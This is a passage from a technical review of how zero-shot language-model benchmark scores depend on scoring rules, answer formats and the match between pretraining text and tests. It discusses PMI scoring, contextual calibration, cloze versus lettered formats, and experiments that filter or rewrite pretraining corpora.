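Supporters of the mismatch hypothesis can plausibly reply that two models may learn the same rare text to different degrees. In that case, knowing what the corpus contains isn't enough to predict which prompt will fail. Sensitivity to wording also doesn't require poor learning, since even a perfect model of the corpus could respond differently to option lists with and without "Answer:" at the end.

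A large spread in performance across rewordings of a prompt shows that the model is sensitive to wording, which is a good reason to test more than one prompt. The spread alone doesn't show that pretraining mismatch is the cause, because ambiguous wording, the choice of label words and the scoring method can also produce it. A direct test would keep the prompts fixed and change the pretraining text.

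## Label words, answer formats and scoring rules

A zero-shot test usually compares the probabilities of a few strings that the experimenter picked, so a model can be marked wrong even when it favours the right answer. Researchers have raised GPT-3's accuracy by more than 20 points on some tasks, with the same model and prompt, by changing how they turn its probabilities into an answer. Unfamiliar prompt wording can't explain that part of the shortfall. Pretraining text still contributes to it, because one of the main faults in the scores is a bias towards words that are common in that text.

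### Synonyms that share the probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how strings that express the same idea have to share a fixed amount of probability, so each string gets less than the idea as a whole should. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may reasonably put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than a wrong but more common option.

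The same thing can happen with the earlier film review. Suppose the model gives these probabilities after "In summary, this movie is", with and without the favourable review in front (the numbers are invented):

| Word | With the review | Without the review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| excellent | 0.07 | 0.035 | 2.0 |
| superb | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4.0 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

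With the review, the three favourable words have a total probability of 0.18, and "bad" has 0.10. But a classifier with one label word per class will answer "negative" whichever favourable word it uses, because each of the three has a probability below 0.10.

One solution is to give each class several label words, as AdaPrompt and the retrieval method kNN-Prompt do. Holtzman and colleagues instead keep one string per answer and divide its probability by what it would be without the input. They call the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

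$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short string that indicates only the kind of task, usually the end of the prompt. In the table, the review doubles the probability of "excellent" and halves that of "bad", so the prediction becomes positive. It would also be positive with "great" or "superb" as the positive label word.

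Dividing by an answer's starting probability corrects for a low value, whatever the cause. This helps when "excellent" starts low because "great" and "superb" take some of its share, but it discards useful information when an answer starts low because it is seldom right. The division also relies on estimates of very small probabilities, which can be inaccurate.

The results for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters are accordingly mixed. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. In the middle column, answers are scored by log probability per token, because each additional token lowers an answer's total probability. For instance, five tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of 0.0024, which is lower than that of a single token with a probability of 0.01.

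| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| TREC | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| SST-2 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| AG News | 75.4 | 75.4 | 74.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI was best or tied for best on ten of the 16 test sets with this model. The 11-point gain on TREC is relevant to the twin-cities example because it came without further training on text that resembles the prompt. But the gain depends heavily on the model. PMI raised the TREC score of the 6.7-billion-parameter version from 30.2% to 61.6%, but slightly lowered the score of the 13-billion-parameter version. PMI did worse than raw probability on ARC-Easy, where Holtzman and colleagues found that many right answers are stock phrases, which are likely even without the question.

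They also tested whether competition between synonyms causes the low raw scores. COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, includes "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 preferred the first, which is wrong. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered that option's log probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less likely, though the meaning hardly changed. They then reversed the questions so that the options came first and the model scored the same ending each time, as in "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". The ending's log probability was now about −12 with either time.

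Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than PMI. The example is convincing, but the overall results are less so. Over eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, reversing the questions raised the average accuracy of raw probability by only 0.7 points, while PMI raised it by 2.9 points on the original questions. For the largest model, reversal lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions are less naturally phrased. If so, the awkward wording lowered accuracy about as much as removing competition raised it.

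### Correcting for common words

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, arrived at a similar correction from a different problem. They noticed that GPT-3 leans towards certain answers even when the input contains no information. In a sentiment prompt with two solved examples, they replaced the review with "N/A", and the model still gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability. Their method, contextual calibration, removes this lean:

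1. Put a dummy input such as "N/A" in the template.
2. Record the probability of each label word, rescaled so that they add up to 1.
3. For a real input, divide each label word's probability by the one recorded for the dummy.
4. Choose the class with the largest result.

If the model gives a real review 55% positive and 45% negative, dividing by the empty-input probabilities gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the prediction changes to negative. The method needs no labelled examples, but it assumes that an empty input should make all classes equally likely. This assumption suits balanced test sets such as AG News but may not suit a real stream of news.

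Language models favor some label words partly because those words are more common in pretraining text. DBPedia has equal numbers of texts in its 14 classes, yet zero-shot GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, the frequency of a label name had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it. Zhao and colleagues took the word frequencies from Google Ngrams, not GPT-3's own corpus, so the correlation with pretraining frequency could be higher or lower.

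This is a mismatch between pretraining text and the task, but rare prompts don't cause it. A perfect model of the corpus might also favour "book", because the word is more common. In the earlier theory, this is prompt bias, and dividing by the dummy's probabilities can reduce it without changing the model.

Calibration raised the zero-shot accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia, from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News and from 47.4% to 57.4% on TREC. It added 4 points on SST-2 and made no difference on RTE, the sentence-pair task. The gain also depends on the dummy input. In a separate comparison on AG News, accuracy was 48.5% without calibration and ranged from 57.3% to 66.5% with different dummies. Averaging over three dummies worked best, but Zhao and colleagues chose that average for its accuracy on AG News, so the gain on that dataset is probably somewhat overstated.

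The 30-point gain on AG News also depends on a low baseline. Holtzman and colleagues got 75.4% accuracy from GPT-3 on the same task with raw probabilities, presumably because they used a different template. Calibration therefore improved the accuracy of a bad prompt, but not beyond what a better prompt achieved without calibration.

Calibration also does not remove the whole zero-shot shortfall. Adding one solved example to the calibrated prompt raised accuracy from 59.7% to 85.3% on DBPedia, from 57.4% to 75.7% on TREC and from 75.8% to 94.7% on SST-2. The example therefore supplied more than a correction for common label words.

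According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), contextual calibration can also perform poorly on tasks with several sentences of input, when it misjudges the bias. Researchers proposed batch calibration in response.

### Option text or option letters

Multiple-choice tests can avoid competition between synonyms by scoring letters instead of words, since "B" has no synonyms. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a standard for testing base models that covers both this lettered format and the cloze format, which scores the text of each option. The cloze format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

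Weaker models need the cloze format and stronger ones do better when they answer with a letter, so Gu and colleagues run both formats and keep the higher score. They tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open seven-billion-parameter model, during training. Its MMLU score with lettered answers stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already well above chance. The lettered score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

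Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found the same pattern. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU with lettered answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 37.5% in the cloze format. A 13-billion-parameter model suddenly improved at the lettered format after about 800 billion tokens. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 78.7% with lettered answers and 60.6% in the cloze format.

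These models had solved examples in the prompt but still couldn't use the lettered format early in training. The chance-level MMLU scores of the smaller GPT-3 models therefore needn't mean that they lacked the facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) traced when a model became competent at answering factual questions in different formats. It could complete sentences and fill in blanks after 70,000 training steps, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could judge whether a statement is true only in a later stage of pretraining.

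Which format works better depends on more than the model's strength. *Models Know Models Best* compared the two formats zero-shot on 22 models, half of them base models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4 | 39.7 |
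| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (working out who or what a blank refers to) | 58.1 | 65.6 |

The paper's explanation is that HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande require a natural continuation, which is what pretraining teaches, while the other tests require the model to compare options. This applies the mismatch hypothesis to the answer format, and it seems partly right. But the prompts exaggerate the contrast. In the cloze prompts for the science questions, nothing separates the question from the answer, so the model has to score "a bacterial population in the bloodstream" straight after a question mark, which is not how people usually write.

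A single solved example often changed scores substantially. It raised the cloze score of Qwen3-8B-Base on CommonsenseQA from 31.1% to 70.8%. On HellaSwag, it raised the same model's lettered score from 29.2% to 84.5%, above its cloze score. One example can't teach a model much common sense, so the low zero-shot scores must largely reflect how the test asked for the answer.

Instruction tuning can have the same effect. The base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 25.2% on lettered HellaSwag, and the instruction-tuned version scored 86.3%. Their cloze scores were 81.0% and 80.7%. The tuned version also did slightly better with letters on PIQA and WinoGrande, so cloze isn't always the better format for these tasks.

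*Models Know Models Best* also reports large gains from a classifier that picks the format for each question, but these gains look unsound because the paper lists the position of the right answer among the classifier's inputs. Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.1% on lettered PIQA, which has two options, about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. If it does always choose the same letter, a classifier that knows the right answer can use the lettered format only for questions where that letter is right. The cloze format then gets 76.7% of the rest right, for a total of about 88%, close to the 88.4% the paper reports.

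### Practice with the format

If models do badly with letters because they have seen too few lettered questions, training on such questions should help. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides good evidence that it does. The researchers compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that time, developers began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or rewriting some of the text as questions and answers. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school maths test.

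Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models further on the same task data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, and some went from chance to well above it.

Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in cloze form. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a lead appeared that was about as large as the one on MMLU. If this lead came from memorising the test questions or learning more facts, it should have appeared in the cloze version too.

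The extra training gave the models correct answers as well as practice with the format, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of format. For GSM8K, it included about 600,000 maths problems, which must have taught the models some maths. But on the lettered tests, there is fairly good support for one part of the mismatch hypothesis, that too little training text in the right format held the older models back, even when the prompt included five or more solved examples.

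According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the OLMo version that learned the lettered format had instruction data in its pretraining mix. The original OLMo-7B, which is the same size, still did better on MMLU with cloze scoring than with the lettered format at the end of its training. The first model may therefore have learned the format more because of the kind of text it was trained on than because of the number of tokens.

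### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring. It tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the likelihoods of the options. In the alternative, the model wrote its answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct one.

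On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 with the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of the four open models much more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional method used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge. The instability therefore seems to come from crude answer matching, which can be fixed with either a judge or better matching software.

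This plausibly explains some of the most extreme results on rewording, such as text-davinci-002's 3% on a choice between two rhymes. It may also account for part of the large gaps that Sadrieh and Štefánik found with a word-overlap score, and it casts some doubt on the ranking reversals that Mizrahi and colleagues reported.

But the comparison changes more than the scoring, because a model that writes its answer can use any form and may reason first. A test of label-word probabilities allows neither, so some of the extra stability may come from these freedoms.

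Some sensitivity to the template remains even with the judge. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation between templates for the four open models was only 0.50. Four models are too few for that figure to be reliable, but the answers to individual questions vary too. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, ranging from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong, but Gemma 2's average accuracy hardly moved, so the gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out.

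None of the seven models was a base model, so the study provides little evidence about the models to which the mismatch hypothesis most directly applies. Holtzman and colleagues ran a more relevant test, using GPT-3 zero-shot on SST-2 with 15 templates. For the 175-billion-parameter model, switching from raw probability to PMI raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8% and reduced the standard deviation only from 15.7 to 14.0 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 63.0% to 71.7%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 14.9 to 16.1 points. PMI therefore improved average accuracy but left most of the spread between templates. That remaining spread isn't all due to wording, because some of the templates also differ in their label words and many were designed for prompts with solved examples.

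## Training models from scratch on altered text

The most direct test of the mismatch hypothesis is to train several copies of one network on different corpora, with the same settings and number of tokens, and then give every copy the same prompts. Any difference in accuracy must come from the text or from chance.

These experiments show fairly clearly that a model does better on a test when its training text resembles that test. They don't show as clearly which kind of resemblance matters, because filtering or rewriting a corpus changes several things at once. Training from scratch is also expensive, so most of the models below have only one to three billion parameters and are far weaker than the best base models of 2026.

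### Matching the vocabulary of a test

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely a corpus matches a test in its choice of words. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of the test's words that are $w$, and $P(w)$ the share in the corpus. The word-level cross-entropy, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q, P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

A lower value means a closer match. The "U" stands for unigram, which means that the measure counts single words and ignores their order.

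In an invented example, a science test contains only three words: "metal" makes up half of its text, and "heat" and "game" a quarter each. In corpus A, the shares are 25% "metal", 25% "heat" and 50% "game", so the cross-entropy of the test relative to the corpus is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. In corpus B, the shares are 12.5%, 12.5% and 75%, which gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.415 = 2.35 bits. Both corpora contain every word in the test, but corpus A has the lower cross-entropy because its proportions are more similar to the test's. The lowest possible value is 1.5 bits, which a corpus with exactly the test's proportions would give. The excess over 1.5 bits is the KL divergence between the word distributions of the test and the corpus.

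Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content. They also trained the smallest model on OpenWebText, an older, smaller web corpus. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent for models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens.

| Corpus | ARC-Easy: cross-entropy | ARC-Easy: accuracy | HellaSwag: cross-entropy | HellaSwag: accuracy |
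|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 | 11.21 | 46.6 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 | 11.06 | 48.5 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 | 11.04 | 49.0 |

FineWeb-Edu is the best corpus for school science and the worst for continuing everyday scenes, so overall corpus quality can't explain the results. Cross-entropy predicts how the corpora rank on both tasks. Missing vocabulary isn't the cause, because each corpus contains about 99.9% of the words in the tests. This comparison is broader than the earlier correlations between accuracy and the frequency of particular terms, and it is better controlled because the models differ only in their training text.

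Kim and colleagues report that cross-entropy ranks the three corpora correctly on every test. The correct ranking on MMLU is probably luck, because all three models scored between 23.8% and 25.2%, about what guessing would give. There is also an exception among the smallest models on SWAG, which asks what happens next in a scene. OpenWebText matched that test slightly better than C4 but gave an accuracy about a point lower.

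The size of the cross-entropy gap between two corpora is a poor predictor of the size of the accuracy gap. On ARC-Easy, DCLM beats C4 by 9.4 points with a cross-entropy only 0.10 bits lower. FineWeb-Edu beats DCLM by just 3.5 points, although its cross-entropy is 0.35 bits lower. The corpora also differ in genre and in how their makers cleaned them, and either difference could affect accuracy separately from vocabulary. Training on five random samples of each large corpus doesn't help separate these causes, because samples of the same corpus had nearly the same cross-entropy.

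### Filtering one corpus towards a test

To get around this problem, Kim and colleagues varied the match within a single corpus. Their UCE-filter works as follows:

1. Count the words in seven target tests, including ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA.
2. For each document in the corpus, calculate how the cross-entropy would change if that document were gone.
3. Rank the documents and discard those that raise the cross-entropy most.

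They kept 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the documents and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection, repeating every run with three random seeds. They also tested the models on four tasks that the filter had not used: LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), CommonsenseQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and SocialIQA (everyday social situations).

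On DCLM, accuracy on the target tests rose with every reduction in cross-entropy, by about 14 points per bit. Since the strictest filter lowered cross-entropy by only a quarter of a bit, from 11.17 to 10.92, the gain was about 3.5 points. Average accuracy on the other four tasks fluctuated without a trend.

That contrast is the most useful result in the study, because if the filter had merely removed badly written pages, the other tasks should have improved too. Those tasks share about 60% of their word distribution with the target tests, but that evidently wasn't enough for them to improve.

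On FineWeb-Edu, the filter lowered cross-entropy more, by 0.39 bits, but raised accuracy less. Accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit of cross-entropy reduction, and the strictest filter raised it by 2.7 points in the 1.34-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points in the 3.33-billion-parameter model. Discarding the worst-matched fifth of the documents accounted for 2.0 points of the smaller model's gain, and discarding another three fifths added only 0.8. Perhaps FineWeb-Edu contains a small amount of text that is nearly useless for these tests, and the choice among the remaining documents matters much less.

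Matching vocabulary may also be a sign of other similarities that help, because documents that share a test's words usually share its subject and style. The UCE-filter changes all of these together. A rival method, BETR, chooses documents whose vectors are close to those of the target tests. It matched the tests' vocabulary less well than the UCE-filter but did better on the target tests in one of four comparisons.

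Leaked test questions could raise both the word match and the accuracy. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the corpora for 13-word sequences from the tests, and on nine of 12 tests they found matches for fewer than 0.3% of the items. They then removed the matching documents from DCLM, filtered it again and retrained the smaller model. The gain on the target tests fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points with the same seed, so verbatim leaks can explain only a small part of the gain. Paraphrased questions are harder to rule out. Spiesberger and colleagues found that string searches miss most of them, and a filter that looks for a test's vocabulary might well favour pages that contain them.

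The filter also requires knowledge of the test in advance, so Kim and colleagues describe its gains as an upper bound on what better alignment can do. A closer vocabulary match does not improve every ability. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, DCLM had the lowest cross-entropy of three corpora but gave the lowest accuracy, 61.0%, compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu.

This is good evidence for one part of the mismatch hypothesis, that the subject and vocabulary of pretraining text affect zero-shot accuracy. It does little to test the claim about odd templates, because a measure that ignores word order can hardly detect unfamiliar phrasing. The filtered models also scored highest with five solved examples in the prompt, so the benefit isn't specific to zero-shot use.

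### Rewriting web pages as questions and answers

Researchers have used language models to rewrite the documents in a corpus, changing their format while keeping their subject matter. If a model trained on the rewritten text is more accurate than one trained on the original, the reason may be that the new format is closer to that of the test prompts. But the rewriting may also have removed errors and clutter, or added knowledge from the rewriting model.

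In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP, an influential version of this method. They prompted an instruction-tuned model, Mistral 7B, to rewrite C4 passages of up to 300 tokens in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

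A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and 85 billion tokens of rewritten text averaged 49.4% on eight zero-shot tests of general understanding and 45.5% on five more specialised tests. A model trained on just the same 85 billion original tokens averaged 47.4% and 43.1%. Both models trained for 300 billion tokens in total, so the one without rewritten text saw each document more often. But doubling the amount of original text instead of adding rewritten text gave 47.3% and 43.5%, which suggests that less repetition wasn't the reason for the gain.

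Maini and colleagues also compared rewriting styles, which helps separate the effect of format from that of cleaner text. The same model rewrote the same source as Wikipedia-style text and as questions and answers, and both versions were clean. With 35 billion tokens of C4 mixed in, training on the questions and answers gave an average of 48.4% on the general tests, compared with 46.7% for the Wikipedia-style text. The difference was larger on the specialised tests, at 45.0% against 40.8%.

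A few tests account for most of these differences. On the general tests, four fifths of the total gain comes from BoolQ and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. On the specialised tests, the gain comes mainly from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts with the answers yes, no and maybe. The model trained on Wikipedia-style text and C4 scored 46.2% on PubMedQA and 57.0% on BoolQ, whereas always answering "yes" would score about 55% and 62%. Training on questions and answers may therefore have made the model better at giving one-word answers without making it much better at understanding the passages. On PIQA and HellaSwag, the two styles differed by at most 0.2 points.

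TruthfulQA is the benchmark on which the rewriting model's knowledge is most likely to have affected scores. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the text. But a model trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites alone scored 36.3% on this test, while one trained on question-and-answer rewrites scored 43.0%. If corrections explain the difference, Mistral must have made more of them when writing answers.

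To check whether rewriting had added knowledge, the researchers compared vectors representing the meaning of 1,000 originals and their rewrites. Each original was much more similar to its rewrite than random pairs of documents were to each other. This rules out rewrites that were mostly invented, but the check could miss small corrections, because fixing one false statement in a passage would hardly change its vector.

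### A replication with weaker signs of a format effect

Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, repeated the C4 experiment with a newer version of Mistral 7B and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. Models trained only on rewritten text scored 1.8 to 5.5 points below the C4 baseline in every style. When they mixed C4 equally with the questions and answers, the average rose from 57.6% to 59.3%.

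Training on questions and answers alone lowered the average score by 1.9 points. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 48.2% to 37.3%, which explains most of the average drop, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 28.0% to 31.7%. LAMBADA takes its passages from novels, so a corpus of short questions and answers is poor preparation for it. Changing the format of the training text can create a mismatch with one test while removing a mismatch with another.

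The comparison between styles supports the format explanation less strongly than Maini and colleagues' results do. Models trained only on the questions and answers averaged 55.7%, compared with 55.4% for those trained only on the Wikipedia-style text. Mixing C4 with all four styles gave the same score as mixing it with questions and answers only. The seven tests include no yes-or-no questions, the type the format had seemed to help most.

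Pieler and colleagues also rewrote other corpora as questions and answers. On CulturaX, a large multilingual web corpus that they judged to be noisier than C4, equal mixing raised the average by 1.6 points for the English part and by 3.1 to 3.7 points for the German, Spanish and Italian parts. On FineWeb-Edu, which they judged to be the cleanest of the corpora, it lowered the average by 0.1 points. This pattern fits better with rewriting mostly repairing bad text than with its main benefit being a match to the prompt format. A better format match should have helped FineWeb-Edu too, unless that corpus already contains plenty of text in question-and-answer form.

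The gain from rewritten text seems less likely to come from the rewriting model's knowledge here. Pieler and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen2 rewrite the same English text. Rewrites by the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the best results, and those by the 7-billion-parameter model gave the worst. Larger models usually store more facts, so we would expect the opposite if that knowledge caused the gain.

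### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

The mixtures above still consisted largely of ordinary documents. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went much further and trained models from scratch on instructions and answers alone. They built the training text in five steps:

1. They collected real questions and requests from chat logs, forums and search engines, and a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates. For example, a request to compare two named people becomes a request to compare "entity A" and "entity B".
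2. Another model represented both documents and templates as vectors, and a search found up to six suitable templates for each document. Five of the searches each covered a different part of the document and one covered the whole.
3. A model with 3 billion parameters filled in each template from the document and composed an answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be text copied from the document.
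4. A judge model rated each pair from 1 to 5, and they discarded pairs that scored below 4.
5. They kept a random selection of the remaining pairs, about three per document, so that the total number of tokens didn't exceed that of the original documents.

In training, each pair appeared as a line beginning "Instruction:" and another beginning "Answer:". Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on these pairs, on the original documents, and on several kinds of rewritten text, always with the same number of tokens. One set of runs started from a corpus of 23 billion tokens, repeated four times, and another from a corpus of 300 billion, used once.

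A judge model marked the written answers in each test. MixEval draws on existing academic tests and has a harder subset. MT-Bench-101 includes requests such as giving advice or producing a piece of writing, and answers are marked out of 10. AlpacaEval directly compares two models' answers to realistic requests, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model's answer.

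| Corpus | Training text | MixEval (%) | MixEval, hard (%) | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion | Original documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| 23 billion | Documents with exam-style tasks | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| 23 billion | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | |
| 300 billion | Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| 300 billion | Reworded documents (WRAP) | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
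| 300 billion | Documents with questions | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| 300 billion | Several kinds of rewriting | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| 300 billion | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | |

Cleaner text alone doesn't explain these large gains well. Rewording the 300-billion-token corpus lowered the MixEval score by 1.2 points, while adding questions raised it by 3.1 and FineInstructions raised it by 9.0. But the judge model in step 4 also removed poor pairs, and Patel and colleagues found that results were generally worse without it, so some of FineInstructions' advantage over the other methods comes from better selection.

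The answers are mostly copied text, so the rewriting model can add only limited knowledge of its own. However, the models that built the pairs selected which passage counted as a good answer to a request, which is a form of supervision that the original documents don't contain.

Format is the best explanation for the 9-point gain, but Patel and colleagues' comparison overstates how much format would matter in practice. The model trained on original documents was given prompts with the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", a layout it had rarely if ever seen, and unlike most models in use, it had no instruction tuning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if both models then received the same instruction tuning.

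The gains also depended on the kind of question in the training text. In the 300-billion-token runs, adding questions to the documents improved the model's MixEval score, but this model lost to FineInstructions in the judge's comparisons more often than the model trained on the original documents did. In the 23-billion-token runs, exam-style tasks improved results slightly on both tests. The questions in both sets often make sense only alongside the document, as in "What club does Helen like?", and people seldom ask a chatbot questions like these.

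Patel and colleagues couldn't use cloze scoring because their models tend to write long answers and give short ones a low probability. A cloze test would therefore have understated the FineInstructions model's knowledge. The earlier tests of base models had the same answer-format mismatch, but there it put the base models at a disadvantage.

### Which kinds of rewriting help

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the rewriting process at a time to find out what makes rewritten text useful. They used the results to build FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

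In the standard experiment, Niklaus and colleagues had the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rewrite FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational. They mixed the rewrites equally with original pages of the same kind and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens. The score is an average over 12 tests, mostly or entirely in cloze form. It appears to be corrected for guessing, since even a model trained on a good corpus scored only about 9 on HellaSwag, where guessing would normally get 25%.

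| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Educational FineWeb pages, no rewriting | 11.82 |
| DCLM, no rewriting | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as a table with one question | 14.83 |
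| Half rewritten as a maths problem with a solution | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues mostly compare their scores with DCLM, but the educational FineWeb pages are the better baseline because the rewritten text came from them. Against that baseline, the varied questions and answers raised scores by 2.8 points, tutorials by 2.5, and Wikipedia-style rewriting, which added no questions, by 1.3. A large gain evidently doesn't require a question format. The difference between tutorials and questions may be chance, since repeated runs with different seeds typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

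The match in format is easier to see on individual tests. With a different rewriting model, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2 by 18.7 points over DCLM. Each SQuAD v2 item has a passage and a question about it, and each rewritten document in this format has a table followed by a question about it. The gain on that test alone adds about 1.6 points to the average across the 12 tests. On HellaSwag, which requires a natural continuation of a scene, the same format lowered the score from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better pretraining data with a closer match to the benchmark's format.

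These tests all put three solved examples in the prompt. Because the examples already show the format, pretraining on it may help less here than in a zero-shot test. The large gain on SQuAD v2 still suggests that examples in the prompt don't replace such pretraining, at least in a model this small.

Using a larger model to rewrite the text brought little or no benefit. With the maths format, the model trained on the rewritten text scored 13.80 when the rewriter was Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, 15.31 with 1 billion and 14.76 with 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters. This counts against the idea that the gain comes mostly from the rewriter's knowledge, but doesn't rule it out, because even a small modern rewriter has usually learned from far more text than the 21 billion tokens in these experiments.

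A rewriting model can produce better training text despite following instructions less reliably. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths problems from each of two models of equal size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen3's problems had a complete solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's, but models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. Qwen3 began 115 of its texts with identical words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. However, SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting tasks, which may have helped in other ways.

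### How much rewritten text to use

Niklaus and colleagues confirmed that rewritten text works best when mixed with ordinary documents. Tutorials scored 12.32 alone and 14.30 in an equal mix, and lists of questions scored 13.12 alone and 14.45 mixed. Maths problems scored almost the same either way, at 15.20 alone and 15.31 mixed. Most of the losses from leaving out ordinary documents were on tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA. Every mixture tested, from 10% to 90% rewritten text, beat the baseline, and the best results came at 60% to 80%.

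Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) include a small zero-shot experiment with FinePhrase in *OptiSelect*, a study of choosing text during training. At every step, their method draws twice as many texts as it needs and favours those whose gradients should most improve the model on a set of target tasks. They trained models with 124 million parameters on three mixtures, with and without this selection. The table gives accuracy in percent.

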